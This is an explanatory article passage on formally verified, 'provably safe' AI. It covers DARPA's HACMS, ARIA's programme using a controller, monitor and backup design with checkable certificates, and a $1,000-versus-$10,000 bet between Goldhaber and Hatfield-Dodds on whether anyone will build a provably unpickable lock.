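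HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, provides a precedent from cybersecurity. Systems with verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by security testers, and one of these systems was a helicopter that could carry a crew. Ammann expects AI to make such proofs feasible for larger systems.

The programme still aims to extend formal methods to physical systems such as power grids. One design has a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and the proof covers their combined behaviour. The water tank fits this design if the AI system is the main controller and the safety rule serves as both the monitor and the backup controller. The specification could set an upper limit on the probability of harm, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing.

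For systems that include neural networks, Ammann is interested in certificates, which are mathematical objects that may be hard to find but are much easier to check. The energy of a pendulum with friction is a simple example. Showing that the energy never increases is enough to prove that the pendulum can't swing higher than its starting point, so nobody has to calculate its path. An AI system could search for a similar quantity in a complicated system, and a small trusted program could check it.

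Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proof work, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions. One part of the programme therefore develops ways for people to write and question specifications. Another studies how the people affected by a system should agree on an acceptable level of risk, which a prover cannot decide for them. The programme also looks for ways to assure a regulator that a proof applies to the system in question, which was Dickson's concern about the synthesizer.

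ARIA changed its plan because of the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement. It did not conclude that gatekeepers are technically impossible, so the new plan is only weak evidence against the original idea. But ARIA, one of the approach's main funders, now expects earlier results from verified software than from a general gatekeeper for AI.

### A bet on a lock

One project Goldhaber and Omohundro list in *Provably Safe AI* is a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. Designers would model the lock and the possible ways to pick it, then prove that none of them works. Hatfield-Dodds praised the project as a compact test of the whole approach and offered to bet that it would fail or that nobody would attempt it. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

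They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a formally verified design that rules out mechanical picking, and someone has made at least three matching locks.
- If the locks exist, Goldhaber wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick them by the end of 2027 and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if an attempt succeeds.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different secure keys, and the people who try to pick the lock can study it in advance.
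- If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or if nobody makes a credible attempt to pick them, each man gives half his stake to charity.
- A member of the team behind the web forum LessWrong settles disputes, and expects to follow the team's majority.

Other participants pointed out that it was unclear what counted as "picking" the lock. One asked about a custom-built device that opens it without damage in some unexpected mechanical way. Another imagined an electronic key that probes the lock and adjusts its own shape. A robot arm that took the real key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket presumably shouldn't count. Omohundro preferred a design that separates the part that senses the key from the part that checks it, so that an attacker could learn nothing about the correct key from the accessible part. Even for a lock, whoever writes the specification has to decide which attacks to include.

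At these stakes, and ignoring the possibility of a draw, Goldhaber needed at least a 1 in 11 chance of winning, or about 9%, to break even. He later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within the previous six months and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI might speed up the work. The first deadline is the end of 2026. If nobody has tried to build a lock by then, Hatfield-Dodds will win the money, but the result will be better evidence that people lacked interest in such projects than that the proof is impossible.
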